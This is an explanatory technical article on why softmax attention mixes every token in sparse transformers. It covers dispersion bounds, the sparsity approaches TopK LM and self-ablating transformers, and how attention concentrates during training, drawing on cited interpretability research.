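# Softmax attention in sparse transformers: why it mixes every token, and how it can be kept interpretable

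## Softmax attention, the residual stream and the kinds of sparsity

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are short strings of text such as words or pieces of words. A transformer trained as a language model outputs, at each token, a probability for every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, carries information from one token to another, and the GPT models and most language models since have kept it. The usual form, softmax attention, computes for each token a weighted average of content from that token and the ones before it.

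Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained transformer computes its outputs. Some train transformers in which most weights or internal values are zero, reasoning that a computation with few working parts is easier to follow than one with millions. Softmax attention fits poorly into such a model because it gives a nonzero attention weight to every token it can attend to.

### Tokens and the residual stream

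A transformer turns each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. The original model used 512 numbers per token; large current models use many thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into predictions for the next token.

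Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier blocks have added. Blocks communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. What one block writes stays there until another block cancels it by writing the negative.

The coordinates of the residual stream are its channels. In an ordinary transformer no single channel is special. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole vector space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Forcing weights to zero changes this, because rotating a matrix with few nonzero entries generally produces a dense one. Training for sparse matrices therefore ties a model to a particular set of channels, which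 makes it reasonable to ask what a given channel holds. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report that one channel in one of their models tracks how deeply a list is nested.

### One attention head

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, eight in the original transformer. Each head has its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the residual stream $x_i$ of token $i$ it computes a query, a key and a value:

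$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

To update token $i$, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token $j$ and obtains a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The head then averages the values with these weights, and the output projection $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

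$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The sums stop at $i$ because a language model has to predict the next token without access to it. Programmers enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The visible tokens are those up to and including $i$. The head's attention pattern is the full table of weights, with one row for each current token. An attention edge is a pair of tokens, one current and one earlier, between which information can pass.

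Suppose a token can see three tokens, and their scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The exponentials are 2.718, 2.226 and 1.105, which add up to 6.049. Dividing each by the sum gives the row of attention weights:

$$0.449, \quad 0.368, \quad 0.183.$$

The token with the lowest score still receives a weight of 0.183. If a value channel holds 1 for that token and 0 for the other two, the averaged value in that channel is 0.183, and $W_O$ passes this on to the residual stream. A lower score would shrink the weight, but an exponential is positive for every finite score, so only the mask can produce a zero. The weights in a row must also sum to one, even when no token is useful to the head. An attention sink is a token or learned constant that absorbs the unneeded weight.

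Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps a head from settling on one token at the start of training. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. For heads of size 64, as in the original model, the standard deviation is then 8, and a token that scores 8 above another gets about 3,000 times its weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax has extremely small gradients when the dot products are this large, which would slow learning. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

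### Where a head looks and what it copies

The formulas above contain two separate computations, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ enter only through the scores, so they determine which tokens the head reads from. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from those tokens and what it writes as a result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to computer memory, where the attention weights pick out addresses and the values are the contents stored there.

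Elhage and colleagues support the separation with a thought experiment on attention-only transformers. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. The second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it far easier to analyse. The softmax therefore affects only where a head attends, and what the head copies passes through plain matrix multiplication.

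In a one-layer model, this split between the QK and OV circuits causes errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into higher probabilities for "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to the current token, the head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models. The separation is less clean in deeper models, where what one head copies can enter a later head's queries and keys and change where it attends.

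### Three meanings of "sparse transformer"

A vector or matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero, and its L0 is the number of nonzero entries. The term "sparse transformer" can refer to zeros in different places.

A *weight-sparse* transformer has most of its parameters fixed at zero. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The same weights are zero for every input.

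In an *activation-sparse* transformer, most internal values are zero on any given input, and which ones are zero depends on the input. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term for models in which a significant portion of the hidden states is zero.

An *attention-sparse* transformer has most of its attention edges at exactly zero. *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such model, called the "Sparse Transformer", to reduce the computation needed for long sequences. In one of its schemes, one head attends to a stretch of recent tokens and another attends to every $l$-th token further back. With 1,024 tokens and $l = 32$, the last token attends to about 64 positions instead of 1,024. The designers fix these edges in advance, while other methods choose them for each input.

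A toy head shows that each property can hold alone. Let the residual stream have four channels, all nonzero, and let the head have four value channels, so that $W_V$ has 16 entries. The current token sees three tokens with the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 from before. (Sparse query and key matrices can produce these scores as well as full ones can.)

| Version of the head | Nonzero entries in $W_V$ | Nonzero entries in each value vector | Tokens with nonzero weight |
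|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse only | 4 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Activation-sparse only | 16 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Attention-sparse only | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

In the weight-sparse version, each value channel reads from one residual channel. That channel is nonzero, so the value is too. In the activation-sparse version, the matrix is full, but an extra step keeps only the largest entry of each value vector and sets the others to zero. The attention-sparse version leaves the matrix and values unchanged and keeps only the highest-scoring token, so the row of attention weights becomes 1, 0, 0.

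Real models often combine these properties. The models of Gao and colleagues are weight-sparse and also mildly activation-sparse, with one in four values nonzero at the points where blocks read, compute and write. This activation constraint does not apply to the residual stream itself or to the attention weights, which are dense because they come from a standard softmax.

Some of the literature blurs this last point. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists softmax beside ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, as an operation that naturally makes activations sparse. But ReLU outputs exact zeros, whereas softmax outputs small positive numbers. The term "graded sparsity" would suit softmax better. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) uses it for smooth activation functions that shrink small inputs without eliminating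 them. The difference may be slight for an engineer who wants to save computation, since rounding a weight of 0.0001 to zero will often do little harm. Someone who wants to explain the model has to show, for each edge, that the rounding does little harm.

Many people also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but in a different sense. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes them as networks that divide a set of their parameters into "experts" and use only a fraction of these for each example. If a router sends a token to one of four expert MLPs, the other three are not used for that token, but their weights are still nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class such models as weight-dense. Routing among MLPs also does not change the attention pattern.

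### Circuits, ablation and faithful explanations

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", applied to an attention head, use the word in an older, looser sense. Researchers draw circuits as graphs but differ on how large the nodes should be. In one common approach, described in the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), the nodes are whole components, such as attention heads and neurons. Gao and colleagues use single neurons, single attention channels and single reads or writes of a residual channel as nodes, and count every nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. By this count, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

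To find out which parts of a model belong to a circuit, researchers ablate them. They fix a part's value at zero or at its average and measure how much worse the model gets. The choice of value affects the result. In one attention head, Gao and colleagues found a query that seemed to be the same for every token. Replacing it with a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token (the nat is the unit of prediction error here), while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much. The head depended on the query's usual level but hardly on its variation, which setting it to zero alone would not have shown.

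Gao and colleagues ablate parts of the model by replacing their activations with average values. To show that a circuit is sufficient for a task, they ablate everything outside it and check that the model still does the task. They also ablate the circuit alone and check that performance collapses, which shows that the circuit is necessary.

An explanation can pass both tests and still be unfaithful, because it may reach the original model's answers by a different computation. A stricter procedure, causal scrubbing, requires that any two values the explanation treats as equivalent can be swapped without loss, and that any part it treats as irrelevant can be replaced by any value that part takes on ordinary data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. They argue that ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual average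 values should hurt a model much more often than they help it. This is plausible for most parts of a network, but attention needs more care because the weights in each row sum to one. If mean ablation freezes a value channel at the same constant for every token, the channel's weighted average is that constant whatever the attention pattern is. The ablation therefore removes any mixing across tokens in that channel.

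The case for training with few connections starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a dense network packs more concepts into its neurons than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. Setting most weights to zero makes this harder, because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few channels has little scope for spreading a concept over many of them. It also leaves fewer connections to check. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, the width in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, a neuron has 4,096 connections to the residual stream; with one weight in a hundred left, it has about 41. The reduction multiplies along a path, so going from a thousand connections per node to ten cuts the number of two-step routes out of a node from a million to a hundred.

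Early evidence supports the expectation for individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. However, a single weight can contribute differently to several circuits.

These counts cover only weights, but an attention head also connects tokens. Gao and colleagues mostly trained on sequences of 256 tokens, over which a single head has 32,896 attention edges. A circuit diagram that shows the head as one query-key channel and one value channel includes none of these edges.

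## Why softmax attention mixes every token into a sparse residual stream

In a standard softmax head, all 32,896 of those edges have a positive attention weight. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes attention patterns as usually diffuse, which makes them hard to interpret and audit. They are diffuse partly because of the softmax formula and partly because training begins with small random weights. Longer contexts add to the effect.

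### A floor under every weight

Suppose the scores in a row of $n$ visible tokens lie between $m$ and $M$, and let $R = M - m$ be their spread. The numerator of each weight is at least $e^m$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at most $e^M$. Every weight therefore satisfies

$$A_{ij} \ge \frac{e^{m}}{n\,e^{M}} = \frac{e^{-R}}{n}.$$

With 256 visible tokens and a spread of 5, no token can get less than 0.0026 percent of the weight.

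Rounding can break the bound in practice, because in 32-bit arithmetic an exponential becomes zero once its score is roughly 90 to 100 below the highest one. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran Google's Gemma 2B and 7B models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. They found no head with a gap above 32.74 between its highest and lowest scores, so this rounding would not have turned any of the exponentials into zero.

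### Nearly equal weights at the start of training

Training usually starts from small random matrices, so the queries and keys are short vectors in unrelated directions. Their scores are therefore close to zero, the exponentials are close to one, and each of $n$ visible tokens gets a weight of about $1/n$. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this for very wide heads, where the scores tend to zero and $A_{ij} \approx 1/i$ for every visible token. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) notes that attention patterns are remarkably uniform at initialisation and sets them exactly uniform in its model of training. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) likewise computes its first gradients with the query-key matrices set to zero, and remarks that random ones behave similarly.

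How uniform the weights are depends on the size of the scores. A convenient measure is the effective number of tokens, the exponential of the entropy of a row:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}\Big).$$

The effective number of tokens, $N_{\text{eff}}$, equals $n$ when $n$ tokens share the weight equally and 1 when one token has all of it. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $N_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ for large $n$. For a row of 256 tokens, this is about 255 at $\sigma = 0.1$. At $\sigma = 1$, the level that dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to produce, it is about 155, and the highest-scoring token typically gets around 4 percent of the weight. Calling the weights "nearly equal" is therefore accurate for small scores and somewhat overstated for scores of ordinary size, but the head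 doesn't select anything in either case.

At this stage the head's output is close to a plain average over all earlier tokens. Neighbouring tokens late in a sequence receive almost the same average, because each new token changes it by only about one part in $n$.

### Dispersion in long contexts

Swapping the two bounds in the argument above gives a ceiling:

$$A_{ij} \le \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{R}}{n}.$$

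If the spread stays fixed while the context grows, every weight in the row must fall towards zero, including the weight of the token that matters most, an effect called dispersion. Veličković and colleagues prove both bounds and then show that the condition on the spread holds in any transformer with a finite vocabulary.

Their proof follows the vectors through the layers. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of starting vectors, which fits inside some bounded region. An MLP is a continuous function, so it maps that region into another bounded region. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average cannot leave the region that the values span. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys still lie within limits that do not depend on the length of the input, and therefore so do the scores. Training can move these limits but cannot remove them. In the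 notation used here,

$$R \le \frac{2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\max_j \lVert x_j\rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can stretch a vector. Most transformers normalise the vectors before these matrices read them, which fixes their lengths, so a head can widen its spread mainly by growing $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

A theorem about sufficiently large $n$ may not apply at the context lengths people use, so the size of $R$ matters. In the test on the code file, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.69 and 4,000 visible tokens, the ceiling on one token's weight is $e^{5.69}/4000$, or 7.4 percent. A typical head in that test therefore could not have given even a tenth of its weight to one token when it could see the whole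 file. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which would let a head keep half its weight on one token until the context reached about 2.6 million tokens. Dispersion therefore limits the ordinary heads in these models at everyday lengths but hardly affects the sharpest ones.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head on a task that needs sharp attention. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the network must output the label of the highest-priority item. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on larger ones, averaging the results over ten runs.

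| Items in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent. In the paper's plots, the attention weights concentrate on the correct item at 16 items and spread towards uniform as the set grows. Dispersion is probably not the only cause of the fall in accuracy, because larger sets also contain closer runners-up. The priorities always come from the same interval, so the expected gap between the top two shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. Even a head that gave all its weight to the highest score would make mistakes if its scores were slightly imprecise.

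In a deep model, dispersion in one layer can contribute to dispersion in the next. When a head outputs nearly the same average for every token, the vectors that later layers read become more alike, which narrows the spread of those layers' attention scores. Veličković and colleagues show that in a model without residual connections where every token attends to every other, one fully dispersed layer makes all later layers disperse immediately. The residual stream prevents this collapse because each token keeps its own vector and the head only adds to it. A later layer can amplify the remaining differences, but the theorem still applies to that layer when the context is long enough.

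Some heads need to spread their weight evenly, for instance to compute an average that estimates how common something is in the context. An even spread is a problem when a head should carry information about only a few tokens, because its output still depends on all of them. Gao and colleagues found this in a circuit whose signal weakens as the context gets longer. Remedies range from sharpening the softmax to replacing it.

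### Why concentration starts slowly

Since the weights begin almost equal, a head can become selective only if training moves the scores apart. Write $p_j$ for the weight of token $j$ in one row and $s_j$ for its score. The derivatives of the softmax are

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_j} = p_j(1 - p_j), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_k} = -\,p_j\,p_k \quad (k \ne j).$$

When 256 tokens have equal weights, the derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own score is about 0.0039. The derivative peaks at 0.25, about 64 times as large, when the token has half the total weight. If all other scores are zero, raising one token's score from 0 to 1 increases its weight from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases the weight from 37 to 61 percent.

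The training signal has the same weakness. If $L$ is the loss, $g$ is its gradient with respect to the averaged value, and $\bar v$ is that average, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j\; g \cdot (v_j - \bar v).$$

The gradient on a useful token's score is proportional to the weight the token already has. It is also zero unless the token's value differs from the average in a direction that affects the loss, and at the start of training the values are random too. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* derives the same factor of $1/i$ from the softmax, and a further factor of order $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. In a very wide head at initialisation, a change to an input token therefore affects the output almost entirely through that token's value rather than through the scores.

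A small gradient does not always mean slow learning. Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which can make up for much of a uniformly small gradient. *The emergence of sparse attention* leaves Adam out of its theory for simplicity. The derivatives explain why attention is slow to concentrate at first, but measured training curves are needed to tell when it concentrates in real models.

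A model may also reach a low loss without concentrating its attention. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the query-key and output-value parameters both start at zero and have separate learning rates. When the query-key rate is 100 times the output-value rate, nearly all the weight ends up on the relevant tokens, but when it is one hundredth of that rate, attention stays close to uniform even as the loss reaches zero. Uniform attention works here because the irrelevant tokens average out to zero, so the output-value parameters can scale up the faint contribution of the relevant tokens. Moving the remaining weight off the irrelevant tokens would then do little to lower the loss.

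*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports an extreme case in which dot-product attention in a recurrent text classifier always converged to a uniform distribution, and altering the attention weights after training did not change the classifier's scores. Only a different initialisation of the query fixed this, and the researchers suspected that the small initial weights had caused it. The model had one learned query for the whole text, so the result may not carry over to a transformer.

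### What averaging does to 20 active channels

The following calculation shows how much this mixing could affect a sparse residual stream. Suppose the stream has 2,048 channels and each token has 20 of them active, chosen independently of the other tokens. A head (or a group of heads acting together) averages 256 tokens and copies each channel to the same channel of the output. A given channel is zero in one token with probability $1 - 20/2048$, and it stays zero in the average only if it is zero in all 256. The expected number of nonzero channels is

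$$2048\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{20}{2048}\right)^{256}\right] \approx 1{,}880.$$

The input vectors are about 1 percent dense, but the average of all 256 is 92 percent dense. Averaging 71 of them is enough to make half of the channels nonzero. The entries of the averaged vector are small because each channel is active in only 2.5 of the 256 tokens on average. If every active value is 1, a typical entry is about 0.01.

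Changing the attention weights does not change the count as long as they all stay positive. It does change the sizes of the entries, and a second calculation gives the score gap a head would need to make almost all of them negligible. If one token scores $g$ above all the others and the others tie, its weight is $e^g / (e^g + n - 1)$. Setting this to 0.99 gives

$$g = \ln\big(99\,(n-1)\big),$$

which is 10.1 for 256 visible tokens and 16.4 for 131,072. Half the weight requires gaps of 5.5 and 11.8. The gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, so going from 256 tokens to 131,072 adds about 6.2 to it. But the average Gemma spreads of 5.69 and 5.82 are well below 10.1. A head with a spread of 5.69 could give half its weight to one token among about 300, and 99 percent only when it had three tokens to choose from.

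Both calculations are idealised. Tokens in the same text tend to share topics and grammar, so their active channels overlap and the average has fewer nonzero channels than independence predicts. If all 256 tokens had the same 20 channels active, the average would also have 20 nonzero channels.

### Dense over tokens, sparse over channels

The first calculation also assumed that the heads copy every channel, which a trained head does not do. A head with 64 value channels can carry at most 64 independent quantities, so copying all 2,048 channels would take 32 such heads. The output matrix also limits which channels the head writes to.

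Written out for one output channel $c$, the head's contribution is

$$h_{i,c} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \sum_{a} (W_O)_{ca}\, v_{j,a},$$

where $a$ runs over the value channels. If row $c$ of $W_O$ contains only zeros, the head never writes to channel $c$, whatever its attention pattern. Suppose each of the 64 columns of $W_O$ has three nonzero entries. The head can then change at most 192 of the 2,048 channels. Each of those 192 can still hold a mixture of all 256 tokens. Counting the nonzero channels of the output gives no indication of how many tokens contributed to it.

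By contrast, when $W_V$ and $W_O$ have no zeros, a head that attends to a single token still turns that token's 20 active channels into an update to nearly all 2,048. Sharper attention alone would therefore not keep the stream sparse in an ordinary model, because the OV circuit would also have to be sparse. *Further investigation of attention superposition*, by Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, models the two properties separately in a toy experiment, where a smaller set of heads must learn idealised features that each have a sparse attention pattern and a sparse OV circuit.

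### Counting tokens that hardly matter

The L0 of a row of softmax weights always equals the number of visible tokens, so it is the same for a head that averages all of them and a head that puts nearly all its weight on one. The effective number of tokens distinguishes these two cases, and the table gives calculated values for 256 visible tokens.

| Row of attention weights | L0 | Largest weight | Effective number of tokens |
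|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 256 | 0.4% | 256 |
| Random scores, standard deviation 1 | 256 | about 4% | about 155 |
| One token at 99%, the rest equal | 256 | 99% | 1.12 |
| One token only | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same effective number of tokens. Even with 131,072 visible tokens, a head that puts 99 percent of its weight on one of them has an effective number of only 1.19. For many purposes such a head does read one token, and it doesn't matter that the other weights aren't exactly zero.

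The effective number also has limitations. It is based on the weights alone, but a token's contribution is its weight times its value. If the 255 minor tokens in the third row had value vectors that pointed the same way and were 20 times as long as the main token's, their combined 1 percent of the weight would contribute about a fifth as much as the main token. The effective number can also be large when one token dominates. A row with half its weight on one token and the other half spread evenly over 65,536 others has an effective number of 512. L0 counts the edges that a complete explanation has to cover, and the effective number roughly estimates how many of them are likely to matter, but only ablation can settle whether they do.

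### Keeping only the largest channels: TopK LM

Some researchers train transformers with sparse internal values but leave the softmax unchanged. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, TopK LM, as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a trained model's dense internal values as a few active features. If it has no feature for a concept, researchers can't tell whether the autoencoder failed to find the concept or the language model never represented it. Training the language model itself to be sparse removes that ambiguity.

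A TopK function at the output of every layer except the last two keeps the 64 largest values in each token's vector and sets the rest to zero. The vectors have 1,024 or 2,048 channels, so the function keeps about 6 or 3 percent of the values, respectively. Takahashi and colleagues phase the function in over the first fifth of training because they found this improves convergence. Their models follow the design of Meta's Llama and have 8, 16 or 24 layers. The team trained them on about 20 billion tokens of web text.

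Each layer still uses ordinary softmax attention, which reads sparse vectors, averages them over all visible tokens and adds the result to the stream. The TopK function then cuts the layer's output back to 64 channels. By the same calculation as before, averaging 256 independent tokens with 64 of 2,048 channels active would leave about one channel at zero, so TopK has to discard nearly all of the channels that such mixing fills. It limits how many channels stay active, but not how many tokens contribute to each one. Mixing can also push a channel out of the top 64 by raising the values of other channels. Takahashi and colleagues list the interaction between TopK sparsity and attention over long sequences as an open question.

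At equal width, the constraint makes the model considerably worse at predicting text. With 24 layers and 2,048 channels, perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on held-out text rose from 9.33 to 11.63, a loss increase of 0.22 nats. With 1,024 channels it rose from 11.76 to 14.96, or 0.24 nats. The wider model's accuracy also fell sharply on some standard tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four answers, it fell from 64.1 to 32.6 percent. On HellaSwag, which asks the model to choose a sensible continuation, it fell from 37.5 to 27.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. These results contradict Takahashi and colleagues' description of accuracy as competitive, with differences of just a few points. The tests where accuracy did not fall much include WinoGrande, where both models were already near chance.

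Extra width makes up for much of the performance lost to sparsity. The 2,048-channel TopK model has a slightly lower perplexity than the 1,024-channel dense model, at 11.63 against 11.76. In a Japanese-language follow-up with the same title, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) compare 3,072-channel TopK models with 1,024-channel dense ones. The figures they label as perplexity match the natural logarithms of the earlier ones, so they are presumably losses in nats. At 24 layers, the loss is 2.246 for the TopK model and 2.465 for the dense one, though the dense model still scores higher on ARC-Easy, at 57.4 percent against 47.1. A wide sparse model can therefore predict text better than a narrow dense one, but the comparison gives little evidence of how much sparsity hurts performance at a given size.

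To assess interpretability, Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each channel's activity spreads over the vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution was mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the dense 24-layer model and between 6 and 7 in the TopK models. A related measure of how many meanings a channel responds to fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. Both measures rose sharply in the last two layers, where the TopK constraint does not apply. Some of this gap is a direct result of the constraint, since a channel that is zero on most tokens tends to respond to fewer words. Lower entropy is therefore weaker evidence of a clear concept than it first appears.

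The steering experiments are more direct. Adding a constant to a single channel in layer 22 made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a passage about a power plant and its engines, which fits the researchers' label for that channel, "work". Early in training, the channel responded to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all of them. A stable channel makes it easier to trace a concept through depth, which is difficult with autoencoders trained separately on each layer. However, the demonstrations are few and hand-picked, and the steered text is often barely coherent. They also test what a channel represents without identifying which earlier tokens supplied its value.

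### Switching heads off during training: self-ablating transformers

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) applies the constraint to a model's components. It adds small gating layers that score the MLP neurons and attention units for each input and keep only the $k$ highest-scoring, with $k$ between 1 and 8. Choosing the top $k$ has no useful gradient, so the forward pass uses a hard on-or-off mask and the backward pass uses a smooth softmax instead. The model carries two residual streams, one with the masks and one without, and training minimises the sum of their losses. In the "local" version, each layer computes its own mask, while in the "global" version, a first pass through the whole network computes all of them.

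The masks act on the outputs of attention heads, after the softmax has averaged over the visible tokens. Each mask therefore keeps or removes the contributions of all those tokens together, and cannot select individual edges within a head. Ferrao and colleagues remove the masks after training, so the model people use is a standard transformer with dense attention and no enforced sparsity. Any benefit has to come from the masks' effect on the weights during training.

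Ferrao and colleagues tested the method on a very small model, with 8 layers, 128 channels and 3.6 million parameters including the gates, trained on simple synthetic children's stories. Perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, which means loss increased by 0.12 to 0.20 nats per token. They report a perplexity increase of at most 20 percent, though their highest figure is 21.6 percent above the baseline.

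The interpretability tests included an automated circuit search on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence like "Then, Tom and Mary went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with the right name. The search found a circuit of 79 edges in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablating ones. These edges connect components such as heads and MLPs, and are not attention edges. Sparse autoencoders trained on one layer needed 7.2 active features per token for the ordinary model and 4.0 to 5.5 for the self-ablating ones, where they also preserved slightly more of the model's performance. Automatically written explanations of neurons, tested on only one self-ablating model, predicted neuron activity a little better there than in the ordinary model, with an average score of 0.46 against 0.41.

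The improvements are mostly in the same direction, but they do not grow steadily as the constraint tightens. In the local version, the circuit had 36 edges at $k = 8$, 30 at $k = 4$, 54 at $k = 2$ and 36 at $k = 1$. These differences are so irregular that one would need repeated training runs before crediting any particular setting.

Ferrao and colleagues also conclude that their models became more interpretable while becoming less sparse, because the L1 norm, the normalised sum of the weights' absolute values, rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. But a model can have larger weights without having fewer zeros. Their results do show that smaller circuits can appear in a model with no enforced zeros, at least on simple text. They don't show how many tokens each head in those circuits reads from, because the circuit search treats a head's whole attention pattern as part of a single component.

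## How attention concentrates during training

The softmax derivatives suggest that attention concentrates slowly at first, but they don't show when a head in a real model becomes selective or how heads develop different patterns. Two experiments from 2026 follow individual heads through training, and measurements on larger models show how far attention concentrates.

### New attention patterns and sudden abilities

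Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many checkpoints saved during training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Each test is a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt gives a string of numbers, then repeats it without the last number, which the model has to supply. The other tests ask for the rest of a word that appeared earlier ("tion" after "atten"), the next entry in a numbered list, and the right name in an indirect object sentence. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

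All ten seeds of the 160M and 410M models passed the copying test by the end of training, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models passed earlier on average, but seeds of the same size differed widely. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of training, so the jump could have taken hundreds of steps.

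Attention patterns changed over the same interval. Before the jump, two of the heads involved in copying attended almost uniformly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy. For example, if the prompt ends in "8", the copying head can find the token that followed the earlier "8" because the previous-token head has already marked that token as coming after an "8".

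To test whether the new patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues recorded a head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one, which kept its own values and output matrix. They did this for one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose. Imposing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the jump. Using fewer heads recovered less, so the ability depends on several heads' patterns.

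The earlier checkpoint's OV circuits could evidently already copy the right content, but its attention did not select the right position to copy from. However, the imposed pattern also supplies the answer's location in that particular prompt. The experiment therefore shows that attention was the missing part, but not that the earlier model was close to finding the location itself.

Many of the highest-ranked heads were turning into attention sinks, and the researchers excluded any head whose weight on the first token rose for every current token. Their figures for chance overlap between sets of heads imply that this left roughly 120 to 270 of the 384 heads in the 410M model, depending on the seed. The analysis therefore leaves out a large part of the change in attention around these jumps, in which heads move weight to the first token.

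Attention is sometimes uneven before it concentrates. In the indirect object test, one head gave considerable weight to "John" before the jump and moved most of it to the correct name, "Mary", afterwards. Different prompts for the same copying task became solvable at different times, so the ability did not appear all at once. The top 16 heads for two prompts overlapped by only 23 percent on average (shared heads as a fraction of all heads in either set), compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

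### Which patterns are hard to learn

Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have a single correct attention pattern, which ordinary text lacks. In the linear-map task, the model sees 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three positions differ between output bits but stay the same throughout training. A one-layer transformer with eight heads has to learn these positions.

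The loss stayed flat for long stretches between drops, each of which corresponded to one output bit. In one example, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, the loss on a single output bit fell to zero while the entropy of two heads fell sharply. Their attention weights for that bit had been roughly uniform, then concentrated on the correct inputs, which the two heads covered jointly. With other seeds, the model learned the bits in a different order and at different times.

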